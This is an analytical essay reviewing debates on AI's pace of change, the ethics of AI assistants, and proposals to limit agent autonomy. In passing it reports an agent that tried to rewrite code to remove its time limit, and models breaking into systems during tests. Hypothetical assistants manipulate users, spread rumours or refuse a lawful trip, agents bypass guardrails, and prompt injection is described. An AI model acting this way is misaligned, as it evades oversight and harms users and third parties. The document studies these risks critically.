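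In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its economic effects so far looked like those of earlier technologies, but thought the risks to computer security and from biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that attackers can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

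Narayanan and Kapoor called an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm is demonstrated, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures had some chance of limiting nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argued, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. This is a good reason to doubt that restrictions would last long. A few months may still be valuable if defenders use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that testing models before release could provide that time.

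Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on politics. They blamed "sclerosis in the federal government" for the lack of investment in resilience, and warned that without that investment officials would have to adopt more onerous and less effective measures. Someone who thinks the investment will not come could accept nearly all of their reasoning and still support the restrictions they oppose.

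### A system that removes its own bottlenecks

Proponents of the *AI 2027* forecast object that if AI can do the research that improves AI, it may become able to solve the problems that were slowing it down. Scott Alexander, one of the forecast's authors, argued in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this self-improvement loop would begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI cannot do "moot". AI companies also take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding agents progressed to writing entire files, and warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

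Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the important limits lie outside the AI system. Improving a model's design does not by itself repeal a regulation, provide access to a hospital's private records or produce five years of drug trial results in one. This argument is convincing for anything that needs time or permission, but less so where the delay comes from a shortage of ideas, which a research system would supply. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

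By 2026 they were testing the matter. In a study for CRUX, their project for evaluating agents on long, messy tasks, frontier agents wrote papers on two open-ended research questions and the experts rejected both. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues added that other bottlenecks might remain even if agents improve, such as a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world experiments. They invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

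1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does half the work of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast, and a decade's progress takes thirteen months. At 99%, research goes about 50 times as fast. Amdahl's law therefore supports slow change only if a large part of research stays at human speed, which is the point in dispute. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that if the bottlenecks turn out to be easy to resolve, people should expect dramatic progress.

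The mathematical proofs of November 2026 do not settle this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written ten days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) saw a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable results and open-ended ones. Finding a proof that a computer can check is a verifiable task, however hard it is. Choosing which problem is worth working on is much harder to grade. But if AI research consists largely of tasks with a measurable score, such as making a model cheaper to run, progress on verifiable tasks may be enough to speed it up a good deal.

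### STABL and its chart

*The missing quadrant* announced the new organisation and set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does.
- Institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
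- Society needs many defences against AI risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, the most neglected, must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues placed these views on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. People at the top left think superintelligence will remove the obstacles. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they too expect it to overwhelm everything else. STABL puts itself at the top right, with people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

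The criticism of the bottom right is the closest to AI ethics. People there treat existing professions, procedures and rules as fixed, and insist that technology adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues credit them with understanding the obstacles well. When someone predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, people in this group correctly answer that clinical trials take years. But they tend to stop there, whereas under STABL the next question is whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by simulating part of it on a computer. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

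Their complaint is fair where a rule protects only the people who already hold the jobs. But drug trials are slow partly because untested drugs have hurt people, and a welfare claimant's right to have a human hear an appeal may be worth keeping even if software would be quicker. People can defend such rules without believing that institutions are fixed. AI ethics researchers have mostly defended the people whom rules protect, but the chart cannot distinguish this from defending privilege because it measures only whether people take obstacles seriously.

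STABL's programme is also in tension with the 2025 forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow change partly because institutions adapt slowly, and STABL now wants to help them adapt faster. If it succeeds, changes that were forecast to take decades may take years. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that this is what they meant by calling the future a matter of choice, but their forecast still depends partly on the slowness of institutions they hope to improve.

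### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The authors' own words show where they moved:

| Matter | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI in focus | *AI Snake Oil*, 2024: "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised" | Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026: "a transformative general-purpose technology" |
| AI that improves itself | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025: "That is why we don’t discuss it much" | Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026: "We take RSI seriously" (RSI is recursive self-improvement) |
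| Changes needed | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025: control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs" | Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026: adapting "will require dramatic institutional change" |
| Export controls on chips | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025: an example of nonproliferation, which policymakers "should reject" | Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026: "a modest intervention" |

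Narayanan and Kapoor's subject changed most. In the guide, they describe "a shift in focus" from what AI is doing now, or will do soon, to its medium-term future. This did not require them to take back the book's claims, because a hiring program can be useless while a language model improves every month. Two days after the essay came out, Narayanan (2025) was still presenting the earlier work in *AI Snake Oil*, a talk at MIT.

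Narayanan and Kapoor also raised their estimate of AI capabilities, though less than the change of title suggests. In their April 2025 essay, they called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents and said AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A commentator in *Lab vs. Life* took the essay to mean that current AI was "not yet ready to have a dramatic impact". In May 2026 their newsletter reported mounting evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Self-improvement, which they had barely discussed before, became the first question on STABL's research agenda. They still do not expect it to produce an explosion, but they now think it is worth watching for.

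The recommendations changed least. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first in both 2025 and 2026, and they remain sceptical that export controls can keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, though they now describe the controls more mildly. Their two statements about what needs to change address different questions, one about keeping AI under control and the other about adapting to it. In 2025 they already complained that government agencies were too attached to procedure. Reform, which they once discussed in the last part of an essay, is now the purpose of an organisation.

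Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a less friendly account on 23 November 2026. She said that AI still does not work as advertised and suggested that people may simply have become used to false claims. She allowed that her reading might be ungenerous and that Narayanan and Kapoor might have moved on. Her account fails to explain their change, because they had announced a new subject and never withdrew their criticism of the old products. Her blanket claim that AI does not work as advertised was also hard to defend three days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

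Watters's other objection is harder to answer. Following the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America, she argued that engineers present their work as progress while they serve the companies and governments that pay for it. She thinks that calling a technology normal makes its present direction look inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they worry more about unchecked capitalism than about superintelligence. Yet in their guide they agree with AI's promoters that the technology "is not going away", and most of their advice concerns how to adopt it well. Their chart classes a school that decides against chatbots as an obstacle that someone should examine and perhaps remove, while Watters thinks the school has made a choice.

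## The ethics of assistants that act for their users

Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow institutions to give society time to adapt. The Knight Institute published both their essay and *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025), in which Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, advised ethicists not to count on that time. Anticipatory ethics means identifying a technology's ethical problems before people use it widely, in order to shape it. A large group around Google DeepMind had tried this a year earlier with AI assistants that act for their users.

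### Working on abilities before they arrive

Some objections to this kind of work are moral. Ethicists who study what powerful AI would do to society partly agree with the companies that profit when people believe AI is powerful, so critics say these ethicists lend credibility to the companies' marketing. Critics of nanotechnology ethics made the same complaint in the 2000s. Lazar thinks some ethicists overcompensate by forecasting catastrophe to avoid being mistaken for salespeople. This exposes them to the distraction argument and leaves them with no advice for the likelier world in which everyone survives but society changes a great deal.

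Other critics doubt that anyone can know enough about the future, because forecasters tend to infer a technology's effects from its internal properties and forget that people repurpose it. Lazar's examples include the early prediction that personalised feeds would inevitably trap people in filter bubbles and the more recent one that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself, both of which proved too simple.

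He accepts much of this second complaint, but argues that waiting for evidence is too costly under four conditions:

- Technical progress is fast.
- Little time may pass between a discovery and its use across society.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four. For the first, he points to models that reason before answering. Earlier language models used as much computation to choose between "a" and "the" as to choose between opposite conclusions, and they tended to build on a bad start. Reasoning models can spend longer on a hard step and go back.

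Lazar disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the second condition. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. Lazar expects uneven adoption, with some areas taking up powerful AI almost immediately and others lagging, which is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and law firms.

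The fourth condition distinguishes AI from human cloning. Ethicists can advise a government on whether to permit cloning but cannot change how it works, whereas developers can change how an assistant behaves. Ethicists can also suggest what developers should build. Lazar says academics are uncomfortable making such suggestions, because reviewers accept speculation about a technology's dangers more readily than about its good uses.

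Lazar's evidence that anticipation works is weaker. He says biased algorithms have done less damage than readers of the literature might have feared, because researchers exposed the biases early and argued against systems that nobody could fix. But Buolamwini tested face recognition that companies were already selling, and courts were already using COMPAS when ProPublica investigated it. These cases support quick auditing more than foresight. His explanation is also hard to test, because if the damage had been greater, he could have said the researchers were right to worry.

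To avoid prophecy, he confines anticipatory ethics to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Someone who imagines a purely hypothetical system has few constraints on her speculation and no way to influence its design. If she also imagines changes to the law and the economy, she has to invent a whole society.

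Within the horizon, an ethicist looks for hazards and opportunities, meaning features of a system that make a particular outcome more likely in present circumstances. In 2025 Lazar described three possible futures for AI agents. They might stall for years because they are too unreliable, match a competent person at a computer, or surpass people at everything. Without predicting which will happen, an ethicist can point out that agents acting for millions of people would tend to concentrate power if they belonged to companies that already dominate search or shopping, and then ask what would counteract this.

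Lazar thinks that such conditional claims cannot plausibly feed hype, but other people can repeat a conditional claim without its condition. In 2024 Scientific American described "big tech's sales pitch" for agents and illustrated it with a sentence from Iason Gabriel, the philosopher who led the Google DeepMind work, who had said that agents could free people to focus on "relationships, personal growth and informed decision-making". Lazar is more persuasive about distraction. He says that only evidence can show whether one issue takes attention from another, and the survey experiment by Hoes and Gilardi supports him as far as the public is concerned.

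Lazar also suspects that transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, lies within the horizon. It would probably resemble today's systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a world much like this one. Ethicists could therefore already ask any company that promises a safe superintelligence how the public would control it, since even a safe and obedient system could leave voters with nothing to decide. This is a good question, but the method suits assistants much better than transformative AI. Lazar defines transformative AI partly by abilities whose effects are hard to foresee in detail, and such a system would soon change the institutions that his method holds roughly fixed.

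### What an assistant owes, and to whom

Gabriel taught at Oxford and worked in international development before he joined DeepMind, according to the Guardian profile *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (Baird, 2026). In April 2024 he and 56 co-authors, most of them at Google, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), more than 200 pages on assistants that barely existed yet. The paper defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that users talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, as the user expects.

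They deliberately defined assistants by their function, so one that sends the wrong email still counts as an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. Defining assistants by what they can do would have excluded that case, a problem for anyone who studies failures. The definition also leaves out moral requirements, so that people who disagree about what makes an assistant good can still agree on what they are discussing.

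An assistant can follow a user's instructions and still violate their expectations, so it should avoid methods that would surprise the user, or ask first. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and one of the co-authors, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant reserves a table, then makes 50 more reservations under false names so that the room will be empty.

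In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a comment in *Nature*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team because it doesn't realise that only the team should see it. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that agents check with the user before high-stakes decisions. Asking first would prevent the lawyer's problem, but an assistant that asks too often is useless. One that asks only before high-stakes decisions has to recognise them, and it could miss this one because sending an email looks routine.

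Meeting the user's expectations also protects only the user. Even if she had expected and welcomed the 50 false reservations, the restaurant would still have lost an evening's income. For this reason, Gabriel and colleagues reject the usual idea of alignment as a relation between one AI system and one person or group. They describe four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anybody.

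The table applies the eight failures to a case in which an assistant finds its user a holiday flat and bargains over the price with the owner's assistant, while other travellers' assistants search the same town.

| Who gains | Who loses | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The user | Its training rewards completed bookings, so it talks the user into whichever flat is easiest to get |
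| The assistant | Society | It completes bookings faster by getting users to spread a false rumour that the town is nearly full |
| The user | Society | It reserves three flats and cancels two on the last day |
| The developer | The user | It steers the user towards owners who pay the developer |
| The developer | Society | It persuades owners to stop letting to residents, because the developer earns a fee on holiday lets |
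| Society | The user | It refuses to book a trip to a lawful protest because officials want a smaller crowd |
| Nobody | The user | It books the wrong week |
| Nobody | Society | It ignores owners with foreign surnames, although no one asked it to |

Gabriel and colleagues left out the case in which the user gains and the developer loses. Strong privacy protection, for example, might deny the developer valuable data and make the assistant unprofitable. They said such an assistant could still be aligned. They also assumed that assistants have no moral standing, so nobody wrongs an assistant by ignoring its goals.

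### Bargaining against other people's assistants

Suppose the owner of the flat would accept as little as €600 for the week and the traveller would pay up to €900. Any price in between leaves both better off, with €300 to divide between them. Two equally good assistants might settle near €750. If the traveller pays for a better assistant, the price might fall to €630. She gains the €120 that the owner loses, so the two together are no richer. But each now has a reason to spend money on a better assistant than the other's.

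Many developers in 2024 wanted assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and colleagues object that this formula doesn't settle conflicts between people. When an assistant negotiates a price with an owner for a traveller whose budget is €900, for example, helping her costs the owner money, but if the assistant is completely open about her budget, she will pay the full €900. They want assistants to be loyal to their users but not too loyal, and suggest that people have rights, such as privacy, that an assistant should not trade off against its user's gain. On this view, the assistant may press for €630 but must not invent a rival offer or use private facts about the owner's divorce.

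This scheme works for lies and intrusions. It helps less with hard but honest bargaining, because it doesn't specify when an advantage becomes disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues leave that to principles people would choose through a fair public process, such as deliberation among a representative sample. They acknowledge that developers currently make many of these choices in private.

The owner may have no assistant and read her messages only after work, when the traveller's assistant has already sent a dozen counteroffers. Gabriel and colleagues warned that assistants could give their users abilities that other people lack, and asked developers to consider non-users too. Free assistants for everyone would help people who now have none, but bargaining would still be unequal because the result depends on how good each side's assistant is compared with the other's.

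Problems can arise even if all the assistants are equally good. Suppose ten travellers want ten similar flats. If each assistant reserves one, everybody has somewhere to stay. But an assistant can do better for its user by holding three flats until the last day and keeping the best. If all ten try this, the first three take nine flats, the fourth takes the last one, and the other six travellers have nowhere to stay. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and most end up worse off.

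Gabriel and Keeling's comment in Nature proposes, as a starting point, that an agent should never do anything that would be illegal for its user. That rule would not stop an assistant from holding three bookings for a traveller, which is normally legal if the owners allow free cancellation. Owners can offer free cancellation because few people take the trouble to abuse it. Many customs depend on abuse taking effort, and assistants remove that effort. The booking site could charge deposits or limit each traveller to one reservation, but to enforce a limit it would have to know which assistants act for the same person.

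Gabriel told Hendrix that the same competition could arise over hospital appointments, and suggested rules for how assistants deal with one another, such as taking turns. City traffic is bad partly because drivers cannot coordinate, and he thought assistants might find arrangements that get everyone home sooner. Vallor compared the danger to the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused by reacting to one another in financial markets. She thought developers could learn by trial and error where little is at stake, but not in health care or the electricity grid.

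### Attachment, trust and private information

To bargain well, an assistant must know what its user wants and can afford. People reveal such things more readily to something that seems to care about them. Some human-like features are deliberate, such as a name, a voice or an icon that shows the assistant "typing". Others come from the training data. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis of common sources of such data, in which a fifth of the dialogues contained remarks that would imply human qualities if a machine made them, such as saying that a film made the speaker cry.

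These features lead users to feel close to the assistant, which leads them to tell it more. According to studies that Gabriel and colleagues review, socially warm behaviour can even make up for poor reliability. This is a hazard in Lazar's sense, because a pleasant manner makes people more likely to keep relying on an assistant that does its job badly.

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its motives, and say that users may place either kind in the assistant or in its developer. In their example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid. She may be right to trust its competence but not its motives. She won't discover her mistake even after years of smooth trips, because she never sees the cheaper flights it passed over. Gabriel and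 colleagues therefore want outside bodies to oversee developers, as well as better design.

Gabriel and colleagues treated privacy as a matter of context, so that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which somebody gave it. For example, a traveller having cancer treatment might ask her assistant to find a flat near the hospital. The assistant could mention her illness to the owner's assistant to win sympathy and a lower price. She would save money without any data being stolen, but a stranger would now know about her illness. Human assistants learn what to keep to themselves, but Gabriel and colleagues said that researchers still had to work out such norms for conversations between AI assistants.

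People can also become dependent on an assistant. In 2023 the company Luka changed the software behind Replika, its companion chatbot, and some users grieved as if they had lost a partner. Gabriel and colleagues judge relationships with assistants by four values: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. These values can conflict. A companion that never disagrees may benefit its user by relieving loneliness, but the user may also lose practice at living with people who do disagree. Gabriel told Hendrix about a study in which 90% of Replika users thought their companions essentially human-like. He added that, on preliminary evidence, this was not necessarily harmful. His Nature comment calls for randomised trials of long-term use, which could show whether companions make people lonelier or whether people who use them were already lonely.

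Gabriel and colleagues support the simplest remedy, which is for an assistant always to disclose that it is an AI. Disclosure prevents deception but not attachment, because people form bonds with systems they know are machines. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues add that developers owe a duty of care to users who have invested emotions or money in an assistant, and should say how long they will support the product and let users take their data elsewhere. Under such a duty, a company could still change its chatbot, but it would have to prepare users for the change.

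Vallor was less comfortable with the technology than some of her co-authors. She told Hendrix that it was a dangerous moment, because companies were building tools that act like caring partners but have no feelings or experience, and had commercial reasons to encourage the illusion. She said the tools were, in some respects, no more like human agents than calculators were. This was mainly a point about consciousness, and she acknowledged that the tools had powerful new capabilities.

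She also objected to the word "we" in sentences about what we should build. In her view, a few governments and large corporations decide what gets built, and their incentives do not match what the public needs. She wanted AI development to become a profession like medicine, in which colleagues regard people who evade ethical rules as unfit for the job. Medicine took a long time to develop that norm, and she thought regulation or public resistance might have to push AI companies to adopt it.

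### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, has also worked with Lazar, who wants ethicists to prepare for fast deployment. They could agree because Lazar's method only requires them to consider what would happen if agents became good enough for people to rely on. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or firms trying to replace them, to control most agents by default. These companies already have the users, the data and large investments to recover.

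Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both sides and may profit from both. Digital platforms are go-betweens, but users can still partly avoid them. A guest who liked an Airbnb flat can arrange the next visit directly with the owner, and a shopper can compare prices on another site. Users have fewer such chances when a platform's agent does all their searching. The agent is also hard to leave, because it may have learned a user's habits over years and a replacement would have to start again. When Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar wrote, ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations.

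They want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which act only for the user and run on her own device or in a private, encrypted cloud. The traveller and the flat's owner would each have one, and the advocates could negotiate directly. An advocate could also combine feeds from several social networks, or decide whether a single article is worth a few cents, which people rarely bother to do. Advocates would need capable models and computing power from sources other than the platforms, and regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. The system would also need clearinghouses, similar to payment networks, to secure transactions between agents and watch for fraud and collusion.

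Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar admit that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and that a small company might start out loyal and later follow the same incentives as the platforms. Their best reply is that agents weaken the network effects that protect platforms, since an agent could run a group chat for friends who use different messaging services. But a platform that can block the agent keeps its advantage, so the proposal depends heavily on competition rules.

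Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar also call advocates, given suitable safeguards, a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. This cannot be right, because the platforms would lose revenue, and the proposal is meant to take power away from them. Other people could lose too. When Gabriel and colleagues warned against too much loyalty, they had in mind an agent that acts exclusively for its user. An advocate would not take payments from hotels, but it might still reserve three flats. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar accept that advocates do not solve the problems that arise among many agents, and rely on the clearinghouses to impose limits from outside.

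Gabriel and most of his co-authors work for Google, which wants to provide the assistant people use. Less than a month after they published their paper, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented assistants as central to the company's plans. According to Fortune, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, envisions one "universal assistant" across all of a user's devices. Readers can fairly ask whether researchers employed by Google could have concluded that it should not build such an assistant.

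Their paper includes the example of the paid-for holiday bookings and says that an assistant can be aligned even if it fails commercially, so it is not an advertisement. But the developer is always one of the parties in its four-party relation. The Nature comment proposes three next steps: more realistic tests, safeguards that keep pace with agents' abilities, and standards and monitoring for agents that interact. None of these would end the platforms' control of assistants. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, none of whom listed a platform company as an employer, did question who should control assistants.

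Gabriel answers that people inside a company learn early what is coming, and so have a responsibility to think it through. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* credits his work as one reason Google trains its models not to pretend to be people. This protects users, though it costs Google little compared with giving up paid placement in an assistant's bookings. TNW also reports that Hassabis has called the AI race "wartime". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes powerful people and institutions breaking their promises on AI ethics under pressure, but admits that readers cannot verify the accounts of private conversations. An ethicist's influence inside a company is therefore least certain when good behaviour would cost the company a lot of money.

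### Which predictions came true

In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, an April 2024 post announcing a paper, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagined millions of assistants interacting on people's behalf. The paper predicted that assistants would soon act across many applications with much more autonomy. This came true within two years. By March 2026, agents could make phone calls, file work orders, open cryptocurrency wallets and work across different applications (Undark, 2026). Agents did not stall, as Lazar had thought they might, although Fortune reported that same month that their reliability still lagged behind their capabilities.

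Gabriel and colleagues were also right to warn that more autonomous assistants would cause more trouble when they misread a goal. Their later comment in Nature cites a research agent that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. Since then, models have broken into other systems during tests. The prediction about personal data has partly come true, since assistants now remember their users, but it is less clear how many people feel unable to switch. Their point about attachment to chatbots was hardly a prediction, because Replika's users had already shown it in 2023.

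There is much less evidence on how assistants will behave towards one another. AI agents now interact in public on Moltbook, a chatroom only for them, but talking in a chatroom is very different from competing for hospital appointments. It therefore provides little evidence about whether assistants will take turns or crowd one another out. Claims about the effects of unequal access also still rest mostly on argument rather than evidence.

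The use of OpenClaw challenges the idea that assistants act as their users expect. According to Undark, people use this software to deploy agents with lasting memory and broad permissions, often without understanding the security risks. Users who do not know what they have permitted can hardly predict accurately what their agents will do. This is also a problem for agent advocates, because people who control their own agents must set the limits that a platform would otherwise set.

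## The case against building fully autonomous agents

While Gabriel and colleagues asked how developers could make assistants behave well, other ethicists concluded that some agents should never be built. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google, later joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that the more control people hand to an agent, the more risk they face, and that developers should never hand over all of it. Unlike the capability sceptics, they assumed that agents can get things done. Some harms, such as emptying a bank account, require an agent that works fairly well.

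### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues adapted their scale from a Hugging Face blog post that introduced a library for building agents. Each level gives the model more say over what the program does. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails:

| Level | What the model decides | In the shop | What people still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It drafts a reply for an employee to read | Everything |
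| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | It passes a complaint to refunds or to technical support | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | It picks the order database and fills in the order number | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | It checks the courier's records, pays a refund, writes to the customer and closes the case | Which functions exist |
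| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The shop has no tool for refunds in yen, so it writes one and runs it | Nothing |

Up to the fourth level, developers know every function the agent can use and can leave out the dangerous ones. The shop might leave out a function that sends customer records to outsiders, but a fully autonomous agent could write that function.

Mitchell and colleagues also denied that autonomy in a machine is valuable in itself. Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and the capacity to act for reasons, and nobody has shown that AI agents have these. So only practical benefits can be weighed against the risks.

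### The argument, value by value

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values. For each value, they asked what an agent could improve or damage, and how this changes as autonomy increases. Their results are reasoned judgements, since they did not count accidents or measure error rates.

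These critics worry most about safety. Individually harmless steps can combine into something dangerous, and nobody reviews each step because agents are meant to spare people that work. An agent that uses a computer through the screen, as a person does, can delete files or charge a stored credit card without triggering any alert. If it can also write code, it might build a process that bypasses a guardrail, which in a surgical robot or a missile system may be there to prevent deaths.

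Privacy suffers because an agent works better the more it knows about its user's plans, contacts and calendar. An agent with access to a user's phone calls and social media accounts could publish an intimate conversation, even though the other person never agreed to that risk.

Accuracy gets worse over long tasks. An employee can correct a bad draft, but a multi-step agent may base its next ten actions on one false statement. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, and a task takes 50 steps. If nobody checks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A reviewer who catches four out of five mistakes reduces the chance of an uncorrected mistake to about 10%. A tired reviewer who catches one in ten reduces it only to about 36%.

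AI agents could help or harm equity. A meeting assistant that displays how long everyone has spoken might help quieter colleagues get a turn. But models absorb prejudice from human data, and an agent that does a whole job may replace the person who had it. The main text of the paper treats the effect of autonomy on equity as mixed, but in the appendix the risk only rises with autonomy, up to a system that amplifies biases "without possibility of detection or correction". That claim is too strong, because Buolamwini found errors in face recognition software without controlling it, and an auditor could similarly compare an autonomous agent's decisions across groups.

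The argument about trust holds up better as models improve. People are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it is usually right, so a more accurate agent may make fewer mistakes, but its user may miss more of them.

### Does risk always rise?

According to the appendix, risk may or may not increase with autonomy for five of the values, including efficiency and sustainability. Driverless cars are a harder case for the general claim that risk rises with autonomy. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that such a car must avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult anyone. Requiring a passenger to approve emergency braking would keep a human in control but lead to deaths. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a car choosing among manoeuvres its engineers provided is not fully autonomous on their scale. That reply would defend their conclusion about full autonomy,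 but not the claim that risk rises with each step towards it.

Mistakes are also not always harder to find at the highest level of autonomy. The appendix describes fully autonomous agents acting on fictional scenarios that nobody can verify or correct. But in software, an agent can discover that its code fails only if it can run that code. A computer also verified the mathematical proofs of 2026 step by step. Giving up human control removes one way of catching errors, but the total harm depends on how well people caught them and what other checks remain.

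In July 2026, the AI Now Institute published a brief, based on research by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, that declared agents unfit for safety-critical and national security uses. Its main reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. According to the institute, frontier models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and developers cannot fix this within the model. The institute advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it does not expect human approval of each action to solve the problem.

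This complicates Mitchell and colleagues' view that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk because people keep some control. If approval is a formality, a multi-step agent may be nearly as dangerous as a fully autonomous one. But taken literally, the institute's advice rules out most coding agents, which routinely read other people's software and run commands. A hospital or a power station has good reason to follow it, but someone writing a game on a spare laptop could reasonably accept the risk.

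### Whittaker on access to private data

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, worries more about what agents can access than about what they decide. In an example reported by TechCentral.ie's *Signal Technology Foundation head issues warning over AI agents* (2025), an agent finds a concert, buys tickets and messages the user's friends about it, which requires access to the user's browser, credit card and messages.

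Phones normally keep each app's data separate. Whittaker told Computer Weekly that Signal cannot read the user's calendar because it runs without root access, meaning unrestricted control of the device. An agent that works across every app would need "something that looks like root permission", she told a conference audience, according to Tech Edition's *Signal president warns AI agents pose serious privacy and security risks*. She expected the agent to read the data unencrypted and send it to a company's servers for processing. Signal's encryption would remain mathematically sound but would offer little protection, because the agent reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. A thief or a spy agency could then attack the agent instead of the encryption. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), she extended the warning to everyone who builds apps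 for phones or computers.

The concert example does not quite prove that agents need this much access. A more limited agent could find the tickets, give the user a draft message and let her pay. This would be less convenient, but the agent would never have to open her conversations. Software with little autonomy can also threaten privacy. Microsoft's Recall, which Signal blocked in 2025, takes and stores screenshots of what people do on their computers. It would rank low on the scale of autonomy but still capture private messages.

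By 2026 Apple's and Google's operating systems included agents that read the screen. Whittaker (2026) announced on 20 November, in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, that Signal would block them. The app now prevents screenshots on iPhones running iOS 27, and does the same on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and noted that the blocking is on by default.

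Whittaker called the remedy incomplete. It does not cover Macs, or agents that find messages in a device's stored files. Users can turn the protection off to take screenshots, which also exposes the people they write to. Her engineers spent months investigating how the agents obtain data because the companies had documented so little. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to publish that information and give every developer a simple way to keep agents out of an app.

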